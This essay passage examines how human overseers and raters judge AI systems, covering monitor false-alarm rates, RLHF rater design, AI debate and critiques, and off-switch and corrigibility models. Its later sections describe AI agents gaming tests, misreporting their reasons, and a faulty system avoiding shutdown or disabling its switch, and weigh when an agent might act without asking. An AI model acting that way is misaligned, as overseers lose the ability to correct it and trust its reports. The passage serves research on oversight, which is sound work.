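Studies of other tasks have found similar evidence. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models' biases were often larger than those of practicing doctors. Most of these models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better.

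A biased model can still be useful as a judge, because recognizing a bias may be easier than avoiding it. GPT-4 answered 33.2% of Zhong and colleagues' questions correctly, but 79.0% when the prompt named the relevant bias and told it to look for it. In 65% of cases, a related model, GPT-4o, could name the exact bias that a question was designed to elicit. But it presumably learned to do this from the psychological literature, and could have learned that literature's disputed norms as well. Such a judge might flag judgments as biased whenever the question resembles the Linda problem, even if the rater had understood the question correctly.

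Before relying on such a judge, a developer could reword its instructions and see whether its estimates change. But a judge that always favors inaction would still pass that check. To find out whether the judge was right about the fraud case, someone would have to read the two answers and decide whether the user should report the manager.

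## Changing the evaluator's task instead of the evaluator

A developer can change what people see and what they have to decide so that their ordinary judgment gives a usable answer, rather than correcting their judgments afterward. This remedy suits the ecological view, in which good judgment depends on a fit between the mind and its environment, because the environment is usually easier to change.

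### One monitor, described twice

Suppose an AI monitor checks a company's coding agents and flags suspicious runs for a human overseer. The overseer knows three things about it:

- 1% of runs are harmful.
- The monitor flags 90% of harmful runs.
- The monitor also flags 9% of harmless runs.

The monitor has just flagged a run. Many people would guess that the run is about 90% likely to be harmful, but Bayes' theorem gives

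P(harmful, given a flag) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

Here are the same facts as counts:

- Of 1,000 runs, 10 are harmful.
- The monitor flags 9 of those 10.
- It also flags 89 of the 990 harmless runs.

The overseer will therefore see 98 flags, and 9 of them will be on harmful runs. Gigerenzer (2011) uses the same numbers for breast cancer screening in *What are natural frequencies?*. A natural frequency is a count of cases in which two things occur together, such as runs that are both harmful and flagged.

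Percentages make the problem harder because each one describes a different group. The 90% is a share of 10 runs and the 9% is a share of 990, so the reader has to multiply each by the size of its group. Natural frequencies already include those sizes, but other counts don't. A dashboard could accurately show that the monitor flags 900 of every 1,000 harmful runs and 90 of every 1,000 harmless ones, but this leaves out how rare harmful runs are. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, point out that people do as badly with counts of this kind as with percentages.

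An overseer who expects nine flags in ten to be real may soon lose faith in the monitor. More than a third of the time, the first ten flags will all be false alarms. The monitor is still useful because it catches 9 of the 10 harmful runs and leaves the overseer with 98 runs to review instead of 1,000.

### How much natural frequencies help

The experiments began with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). Across 15 problems, 16% of answers were right when the information was given as probabilities and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. Among 48 physicians, the figures for a mammography problem were 8% and 46%. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a smaller gain, from 19.7% to 38.8%. The taxi problem was an exception, as natural frequencies barely improved answers to it, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage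 could not say why.

A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found much lower accuracy overall. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that people in the studies it covered were right 4% of the time on average with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many people had turned the natural frequencies back into probabilities before calculating. They suggest that school had taught these people to see probabilities as the proper way to do such problems.

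A diagram can work better than text. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, people solved 42% of problems when a text gave the natural frequencies, and 60% when a tree diagram, which splits the total into groups, gave them instead. The median time per problem fell from about four and a half minutes to three. When the problems used probabilities, a tree raised accuracy from 6% to 22%. These results give some support to the view that people mainly need to see one group inside another. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, describe this view as the main rival to the ecological explanation, which is that natural frequencies help because evolution has made them easy for people to process. A developer designing a dashboard can use both counts and trees without settling which explanation is right.

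In the monitor example, the developer can print "9 of 98 flags are real", so nobody has to calculate it. Natural frequencies are more useful when the overseer knows something the dashboard leaves out. If 5 of the 9 real flags and 10 of the 89 false ones involve payments, an overseer looking at a flagged payment can see that 5 in 15 such flags are real.

These counts come from past runs, and a new agent may behave differently, which may also change the monitor's hit rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that mammography misses a larger share of cancers in younger women, who also have fewer of them. Likewise, a better agent might cause harm less often but in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Natural frequencies work best in conditions close to a small world, where someone has already counted the cases. This is slightly awkward for Gigerenzer, because his main criticism of the heuristics-and-biases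 program is that it treats the whole world as a small one.

### Whether training lasts

Gigerenzer gave the mammography problem to 160 gynecologists at the start of a training session. He reports that 60% of them put the chance of cancer after a positive test at 80% to 90%, and 19% put it at 1%. His Association for Psychological Science column, *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, reports that 21% understood the problem before a one-hour lecture on natural frequencies and 87% afterward.

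Those results don't show what the doctors remembered a month later, but *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer that did measure retention. People who learned to insert probabilities into Bayes' theorem reached about 60% accuracy, then fell to about 20% after five weeks. People who learned to draw natural frequencies reached 75–90% and stayed at that level. But when the experimenters offered a reward for correct answers, people taught to use probabilities kept an accuracy of about 70%, partly because some had reviewed the material.

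Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 medical students before and after an hour of training. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89% on a question with natural frequencies, and from about 35% to 64% on one with probabilities. One question was about a choir and the other about poisonous mushrooms, so the format may not explain all of the gap in accuracy between them. The students answered the same two questions both times, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

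*Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* (Pighin, Ghin and Tentori, 2026) makes that second weakness look more serious. Its 256 participants worked on problems in natural frequencies and, a day later, practiced on six new ones. During practice, one group got highlighted text and was told whether each answer was right, a second group also watched an animation, and a third got no help or feedback. All three groups improved, and neither kind of help had a consistent advantage over practice alone. In the practice-only group, accuracy on questions about positive test results rose from 35% to 60%, and was still 59% about a week later. The experiment shows that a developer who trains overseers needs a second group that only practices. It doesn't show that the gynecologists' lecture was useless, because the help it tested was very light and didn't include teaching people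 how to draw a tree.

### Boosts and nudges

In psychology, a boost is an intervention that improves people's ability to make decisions. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) contrasts it with a nudge, which steers people in a particular direction while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is a nudge, while teaching them how interest accumulates is a boost. Removing the intervention often shows which kind it was, since a skill should remain and the effect of a default usually won't.

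The distinction follows the older dispute over heuristics and biases. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made nudging famous, drew heavily on Kahneman and Tversky's work. Gigerenzer argues that governments justify nudging by claiming that biases are too stubborn to fix, and he thinks natural frequencies are evidence against that claim.

It isn't clear how well nudges work. A meta-analysis of more than 200 studies by Mertens and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of d = 0.43, which means the average nudged person would score higher than about two thirds of people who weren't nudged. But Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the data to correct for journals being more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and concluded that no evidence for nudges remained. Bakdash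 and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, also found that results at the low end were missing, but thought nudges worked in some settings, though not generally.

This argument is about an average over very different interventions, so some nudges may well work. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, says that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors. Boosts deserve the same scrutiny, and the practice-only group in Pighin and colleagues' experiment is a good example of it.

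A pension nudge succeeds if people save more, because saving is the goal, but a developer collects ratings to find out what people think, so the more a nudge changes the ratings, the less the developer learns. Suppose raters have no preference between two answers about bread, but the interface preselects the shorter one and 60% of them leave it selected. The reward model will then score the shorter answer 0.4 higher, even though no rater prefers it. A boost, such as teaching raters to notice when a paragraph repeats an earlier one, at least leaves the verdict to them.

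### Ratings as survey answers

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine their answers. They think RLHF falls short of the standards survey researchers apply to their own work, such as checking that a question measures what it is supposed to and establishing which population the respondents represent.

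Some of these fixes are easy to make. Raters may understand "helpful" in different ways, and Ghafouri and colleagues mention that it can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. A developer can ask about each of these separately and see which one most affects the overall choice. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite findings that survey results change a lot when people can answer "I don't know", which suggests giving raters that option. The developer then has to decide how to count those answers. If raters choose "I don't know" mostly on hard questions, deleting those answers leaves a data set in which people seem surer than they are.

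*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* lists as open questions how to measure the effect of a rating interface and whether labeling many pairs changes a rater's preferences.

### Teaching raters the formula

A developer can go further and train raters to choose the way the reward model's formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared short clips of a delivery vehicle driving on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination.

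Suppose two clips start 10 moves from the destination. In clip A, the vehicle takes 3 moves, picks up 2 coins and ends 11 moves away. In clip B, it drives 3 moves straight toward the destination and ends 7 away. A scores −1 within the clip and B scores −3, so A is ahead by 2. Adding the best possible rest of the trip brings A to −1 + 50 − 11 = 38 and B to −3 + 50 − 7 = 40, so B is ahead by 2. A rater with β = 1 who judges by points scored picks A 88% of the time, and one who judges by the quality of the driving picks B 88% of the time, though both want the same thing. If the developer's formula assumes a rule the rater isn't using, the reward model will learn the wrong values.

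The researchers tried displaying the relevant number next to each clip, training people to calculate it, and rewording the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to use the first rule, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the second.

| What the researchers changed | Rule they wanted people to use | Did choices fit the rule better? | Did the reward model learn better values? |
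| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the number | Points scored | Yes | Yes |
| | Quality of decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on the same task | Points scored | Yes | No, worse |
| | Quality of decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on a different task | Points scored | Yes | Yes |
| | Quality of decisions | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Points scored | Slightly | Yes |
| | Quality of decisions | Not clearly | Yes |

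Displaying the number worked well, but a developer can't do this in practice, because calculating it requires knowing what the rater values. The other experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. Still, the last two columns diverge in both directions. People taught to judge by points scored did so, but the reward model learned worse values from them. The reward model improved when people were taught to judge decisions on one task, even though they didn't apply the rule to another, probably because they were tired. Apparently, making raters fit the formula doesn't always produce better training data.

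In a further experiment with random events, asking people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved them significantly toward a different rule from the one the researchers had in mind. So a developer should test a new wording before assuming raters will understand it as intended.

These rules mostly lead to the same rating for a single chatbot answer, but they can lead to different ratings when people judge an agent's work over many steps. If an agent skips its tests but happens to write correct code, the outcome is good and the method is bad, so raters need to know which to judge.

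### Rubrics and short decision trees

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria to score separately, are a more familiar way to structure a judgment. A rubric for the bread answers might include whether the answer names a cause that fits what the person described, whether it says what to do next, and, to address padding directly, whether any paragraph could be cut without loss.

A rubric doesn't guarantee better judgments. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers were slower and less accurate when they scored documents with detailed rubrics than when they compared two documents. The rubric itself may not have been the problem, because scoring one document is a different task from comparing two. Still, a developer should measure evaluators' accuracy with a rubric before paying for the extra time it takes.

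Researchers in the ecological tradition would probably prefer something shorter, like the three questions for heart attack patients. For a flagged agent run, a decision tree might look like this:

1. Did the agent change anything outside its assigned folder? If so, stop the run.
2. If not, can someone undo what it did? If not, ask a second reviewer.
3. If so, does the agent's report match the log? If not, ask a second reviewer. If it does, let the run continue.

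An overseer can apply this the same way at the end of a shift as at the beginning. Someone still has to test the questions on past runs, and the answers have to be hard to fake. An agent can easily write a report that sounds honest, so the log should come from a system the agent can't edit.

### Where Kahneman agrees

Both Gigerenzer's side and Kahneman's have used structured judgment. In the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned the interview that the Israeli army used to assess recruits. He told interviewers to ask factual questions about six traits, score each trait before moving to the next, and only then close their eyes and give an overall impression. The six scores together predicted a recruit's performance better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, the overall impression did about as well as the six scores, apparently because the interviewers formed it after collecting the facts.

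Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein recommend much the same in *Noise* (2021). They advise organizations to split a decision into separate assessments, keep these independent, and delay the overall judgment until the end. They also advise collecting several people's judgments before those people talk to each other. Raters of the bread answers therefore shouldn't see one another's scores before giving their own, since errors they copy from each other won't average out.

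Kahneman and his co-authors give this advice to protect judgment from bias and noise, while Gigerenzer gives it so that people get information in a form they handle well. A developer can follow the advice without choosing between these reasons, and it seems to be the largest area of practical agreement in the dispute.

### Critiques

An AI system can also change the evaluator's task by doing part of the search. In Shah and colleagues' example, a second AI picks out the doubtful lines in a long contract.

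In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who saw a model's critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticize code. It sometimes described bugs that weren't there, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

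Invented flaws become a bigger problem as the answers get better, for the same reason that most of the monitor's flags are false. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 80% of bad answers and invents one in 30% of good ones. If 50 of 100 answers are bad, the critic produces 40 real criticisms and 15 invented ones. If training reduces the bad answers to 10, it produces 8 real criticisms and 27 invented ones. A rater who has learned to trust the critic will now mark down many good answers, even though the critic hasn't changed. The developer could tell raters that about 8 in 35 criticisms are currently real, and update the figure after each round of training.

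The form of the help matters too. Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts. When the assistant showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched how often the assistant was right. This fits the ecological view, because the more successful version let people judge the evidence themselves.

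### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still tell which side had won.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading a short argument for each side didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates worked better. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, people judged questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without any help. Judges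 were also more accurate when the debaters had been optimized to be more persuasive.

These judges had little reason to care which answer was right, but in 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested people with strong prior beliefs on disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for skeptics, so debate apparently helps least when the judge starts out furthest from the truth.

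In the reading experiments, debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see that the quotations were genuine. Many real tasks lack this advantage. In a debate about whether four paragraphs on bread are more helpful than two sentences, neither side can quote a passage that settles the matter. Both debaters could offer good reasons, and the judge might side with the more fluent one.

### When help changes the answer

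All of these methods influence the person whose judgment the developer wants to learn. How much that matters depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the developer's judgment, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide.

If raters are there to apply a company's house style, training them in that style is part of the job. If they are supplying evidence about whether a diagnosis is correct, training may improve that evidence, but a mistake in the training will lead them all to make the same error. If they represent the public on what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, teaching them the company's view defeats the purpose of asking them. Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate dimensions and treating each one according to the raters' role in it. Accuracy, house style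 and acceptability could then have different raters and different amounts of training.

The experiments with the delivery vehicle can't show whether training changes what people want. The researchers told participants what each coin and move was worth, so participants had no preferences of their own for the training to change. With the bread answers, a rater who spends an hour learning to penalize repetition may come to dislike it. A developer could check for this by asking some raters to pick answers for their own use before and after the training, and comparing their choices with those of raters who spent the hour on something else.

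Testing whether help improves accuracy is harder on the tasks where people need the help most. Researchers can measure accuracy only when they know the right answer, so nearly all the evidence comes from questions with an answer key. A developer can get somewhat closer to real work by planting harmful actions in ordinary agent runs and counting how many the overseers catch with and without help. But people can only plant the kinds of harm they think of, so overseers who catch 9 out of 10 planted actions may do much worse on other kinds.

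## When an AI system should defer to a human overseer

Even with a well-designed task, overseers will miss some harmful actions and stop some harmless ones, so developers have to decide what an AI system should do when it disagrees with an overseer. One example is the disagreement between the agent reorganizing a company's files and the overseer who stopped it on a hunch that the agent had good reason to doubt.

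The agent can stop without changing its mind, because deferring to a decision means acting on it whether or not one believes the judgment behind it. Soccer players accept a penalty they think the referee got wrong, because otherwise nobody could finish a match. Similarly, the agent could stop, report that it still considers the files safe to move, and leave the decision to the overseer. If it also adopted the overseer's belief, it would be sycophantic, and the overseer would lose a second opinion.

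### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a system whose goal is to serve a person would let that person switch it off. In the model, the system is considering one action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or veto the action. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it doesn't know for certain whether the person wants this action.

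Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that moving the files is worth +10 to the company, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 because other programs depend on the old locations. The overseer decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whether the move is good or bad.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Moves the files without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
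| Defers to an overseer who is always right | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Defers to an overseer with error rate e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e |

Deferring beats acting when the overseer's error rate, e, is below 0.4. If the agent were 90% sure the move was good, acting would be worth 8 and deferring 9 − 10e, so e would have to be below 0.1. When a good move gains as much as a bad one loses, deferring is better only if the overseer is wrong less often than the agent expects to be.

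An overseer who approves everything also approves the 40% of moves that are bad, so deferring to them yields 2, the same as acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that if the person's answer is unrelated to the action's value, waiting for it is never better than the better of acting without asking and not acting. An inattentive overseer may do slightly better. One who approves 95% of good moves and 80% of bad ones gets 5.7 − 3.2 = 2.5, but the agent should still act without asking if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.5.

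If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out well or badly. A system that is certain will wait only for a person who never errs. Sometimes the system is right not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the system might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

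Making a system as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety would leave it unable to identify which actions are worth proposing.

### What the overseer doesn't know

The person in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth. Real overseers often know less than the system about some things and more about others. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that always deferring can be a mistake in such cases, even if the person reasons perfectly.

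In their example, a user wants to delete some files and an AI assistant has code for the job. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

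If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The average result is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code at worst fails harmlessly.

The assistant could instead tell the user which code it has. The user would then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2, and the assistant would never have to act on its own. Garber and colleagues prove that a system able to pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to the person without any loss. This can fail when messages are limited, and allowing limited messages sometimes makes the best policy less deferential than allowing none. Real systems will usually have this limit, since an agent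 that has read 10,000 files can't pass everything on in a form an overseer could absorb. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a related case, in which the AI privately knows how good its proposals are and the person privately knows what they want.

### Following orders or working out what people want

The off-switch game is about approving a single action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot can follow every order, or it can infer what the person wants from all the orders so far and do whatever best serves that.

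"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to infer what they want, then acts on that. The paper proves that if the inferring robot's model of the person is right, that robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better unless the person never errs. Its advantage is eventually largest when the person makes many mistakes, though it then takes longer to learn what they want. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only orders that call for the best action.

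But the model may leave something out. Suppose an agent assumes that a manager wants only low prices and fast delivery. The manager keeps ordering from a slower, more expensive supplier because it protects customer data better. No weighting of price and speed makes this order sensible, so the agent will treat it as an error however often the manager repeats it. Likewise, the dinner guest in Arkes and colleagues' example looked irrational to an observer who didn't know he was being polite.

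Milli and colleagues simulated this problem. Robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. So a developer who is unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

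They also suggest a check in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and records whether its model could explain each one. If many of the orders don't fit the model, the robot concludes that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. A strange order therefore counts as evidence against the robot's model before it counts as evidence against the person. This is a sensible default in the wider dispute too, since critics of the heuristics-and-biases program say that researchers often doubted the people they studied before doubting their own models.

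The simulated people made only random errors, so the experiments don't show how the robot would handle someone with a systematic bias. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the system's own estimate is wrong

In the worked case, the agent compares the overseer's error rate with its own chance of being wrong. If it underestimates how often it is wrong itself, it will defer too rarely. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error causes a loss of 50, which lowers the expected result by 2.5, while the most the system can gain is 2. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that continuing is better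 whatever the person says. If the designers make the system shut down whenever the person orders it, the person can choose a plan that is worth 1 when the system works and stop the system when it doesn't, for an expected result of 0.9.

The same reasoning applies to the file agent. Suppose it is 95% sure that a move is good, and the overseer is wrong 20% of the time. By the agent's estimate, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 7.5, so it acts. But its designer thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would make the agent just as confident about a move that costs the company 100. From the designer's point of view:

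- Acting is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100, or about 3.6.
- Deferring is worth 0.95 × 7.5 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100, or about 6.1.

Deferring is better even though the overseer judges ordinary moves less well than the agent does, and it would still be better if the overseer caught only three in ten of the disasters. An overseer who never caught any would be no use, so this reason to defer still requires competent people, but it requires much less competence than the off-switch game does.

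Deference applies best to orders to stop, because stopping usually does little harm. An overseer who wrongly halts a file-management agent wastes an afternoon. If the overseer wrongly orders it to delete the backups, obeying could do permanent damage, so the agent should at least ask for confirmation.

Carey also found that automatic shutdown fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the button works, which a faulty system would have a reason to do. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small component that people can verify, instead of on everything the system believes about human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result covers only systems that already try to serve people, and proposes a method for making a system with any goal accept changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds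 acceptance of correction into the system's utilities, and proves that this works in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of their game, which is that the system can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference therefore depends on what other sources of information the system has. A system that has learned a lot about people from their writing may act on its own prediction of the overseer's answer instead of waiting for it.

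### When an overseer's intuition is reliable

How low e is depends on the overseer and the task. In 2009, Kahneman published a paper on expert intuition with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They had expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood tests do. People who pick stocks have plenty of practice, but prices offer few reliable cues. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

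Gigerenzer could accept most of this, since the first condition is much like the fit that ecological rationality requires.

People who oversee AI agents often lack both conditions. A new version of an agent may fail in different ways from the last one, so cues that worked for the old version may mislead. Feedback is also one-sided. If an overseer lets a harmful run continue, someone may eventually notice the damage, but nobody finds out what a stopped run would have done, so an overseer who stops too many harmless runs has no way to learn this. A developer could let some stopped runs finish in a copy of the system where they can't do harm, and show the overseers the results.

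### Stable and uncertain worlds

In a 2022 book, Gigerenzer argued more generally that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, and that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this the stable-world principle. On this view, we would expect an AI system to beat people at chess, but it should defer to them about which job candidate will do well.

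Gigerenzer's view seems to conflict with that of Kahneman and Klein, who trust intuition least in irregular environments. Both views could be right, because Kahneman and Klein are discussing whether people are accurate, while Gigerenzer is discussing whether people are more accurate than algorithms. In an irregular environment, people could do badly and algorithms could do worse. The off-switch game depends on how people compare with algorithms.

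One of Gigerenzer's main examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches. It missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak and later overestimated cases for long periods. He and his colleagues showed that simply assuming the latest official figure still held would have roughly halved its average error. This is good evidence for simple rules in a changing world, but weaker evidence for human judgment, because a computer can apply that rule as easily as a person can.

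Forecasting tournaments test the claim more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks people and language models about events that haven't happened yet. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and an 80% forecast for something that happens scores 0.04. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model. Models had already overtaken the general public. The institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

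If uncertainty itself were the obstacle for algorithms, we would expect the gap to persist, but it was shrinking steadily, and models have improved a great deal since that report. Gigerenzer could answer that language models, unlike Google Flu Trends, learn from human writing and so may have picked up people's rules for uncertain situations. That would explain the result, but then developers could no longer use the stable-world principle to decide when an AI system should defer. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a good enough reason to make a system defer, especially since few overseers are superforecasters.

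A human overseer often has relevant information that the AI system lacks. The overseer may know that a client is about to sue, or that a colleague is using the old folder this week. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, such facts can make a person's hunch more accurate than a forecast that is usually better.

### Developers' shortcuts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the job into small tasks. They rarely watched it while it worked, and they relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the result.

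| Shortcut | When it should work |
| --- | --- |
| Checking the agent's plan instead of what it did | The agent follows its plans |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests cover what matters, and the agent hasn't written code just to pass them |
| Skimming code, summaries and explanations | Serious errors are visible at a glance |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar topics | The agent is reliable where the developer isn't |

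While analyzing the interviews, the researchers disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, as the two psychological programs might have. They agreed to call them imperfect but necessary. Reading every line takes a long time, especially since developers find an agent's code harder to follow than their own and have to review it again after each fix.

The interviews give some reasons to doubt that the conditions in the right-hand column hold. One developer estimated that agents are wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, and are just as confident when they are wrong. Wen and colleagues found that training can produce programs that pass an evaluator's tests and are still wrong. A developer said of using an unfamiliar code library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" In terms of the off-switch game, that developer approves everything in the cases where mistakes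 are hardest to see.

Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. As with raters, agreement means much less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

The study doesn't measure how often the shortcuts failed. Twelve of the developers worked at one large technology company, the interviews took place in mid-2025, and most of the tasks were small. Some developers were far more careful with important work, including one who read and approved every line. On longer tasks, developers would have more to read and would probably rely more on the plan and the tests.

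### Relying too much on AI, or checking everything

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the doctors whose advice had no errors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including checking its output. The trial had no group that worked without AI advice, so some of the difference may come from missing out on good advice. But the difference would have been smaller if the doctors had caught every planted error.

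Relying on an AI system can also erode the skills people need to oversee it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before it was introduced and about 22% afterward. The researchers compared different patients from different periods, so something else could have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real, overseers could make more errors just because the system is usually good enough to rely on.

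Having a human check every decision has problems too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier using their expertise selectively, such as by looking for points the AI had awarded wrongly or concentrating on borderline grades.

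Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own actions (a tired person has less), and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a human signature on every decision fails that test if the person would have signed anyway.

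### What the EU and OpenAI ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

This puts a finding from research on biases into law, but awareness is a modest remedy, as the trained doctors show. The article also doesn't set a minimum number of errors that overseers must catch, though a company could plant errors and measure how many they catch. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the law to conflict with the shortcuts they observed, particularly where developers work on high-risk systems. But the article allows for the ecological remedy, since its requirements cover the system's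 design as well as the overseer's state of mind.

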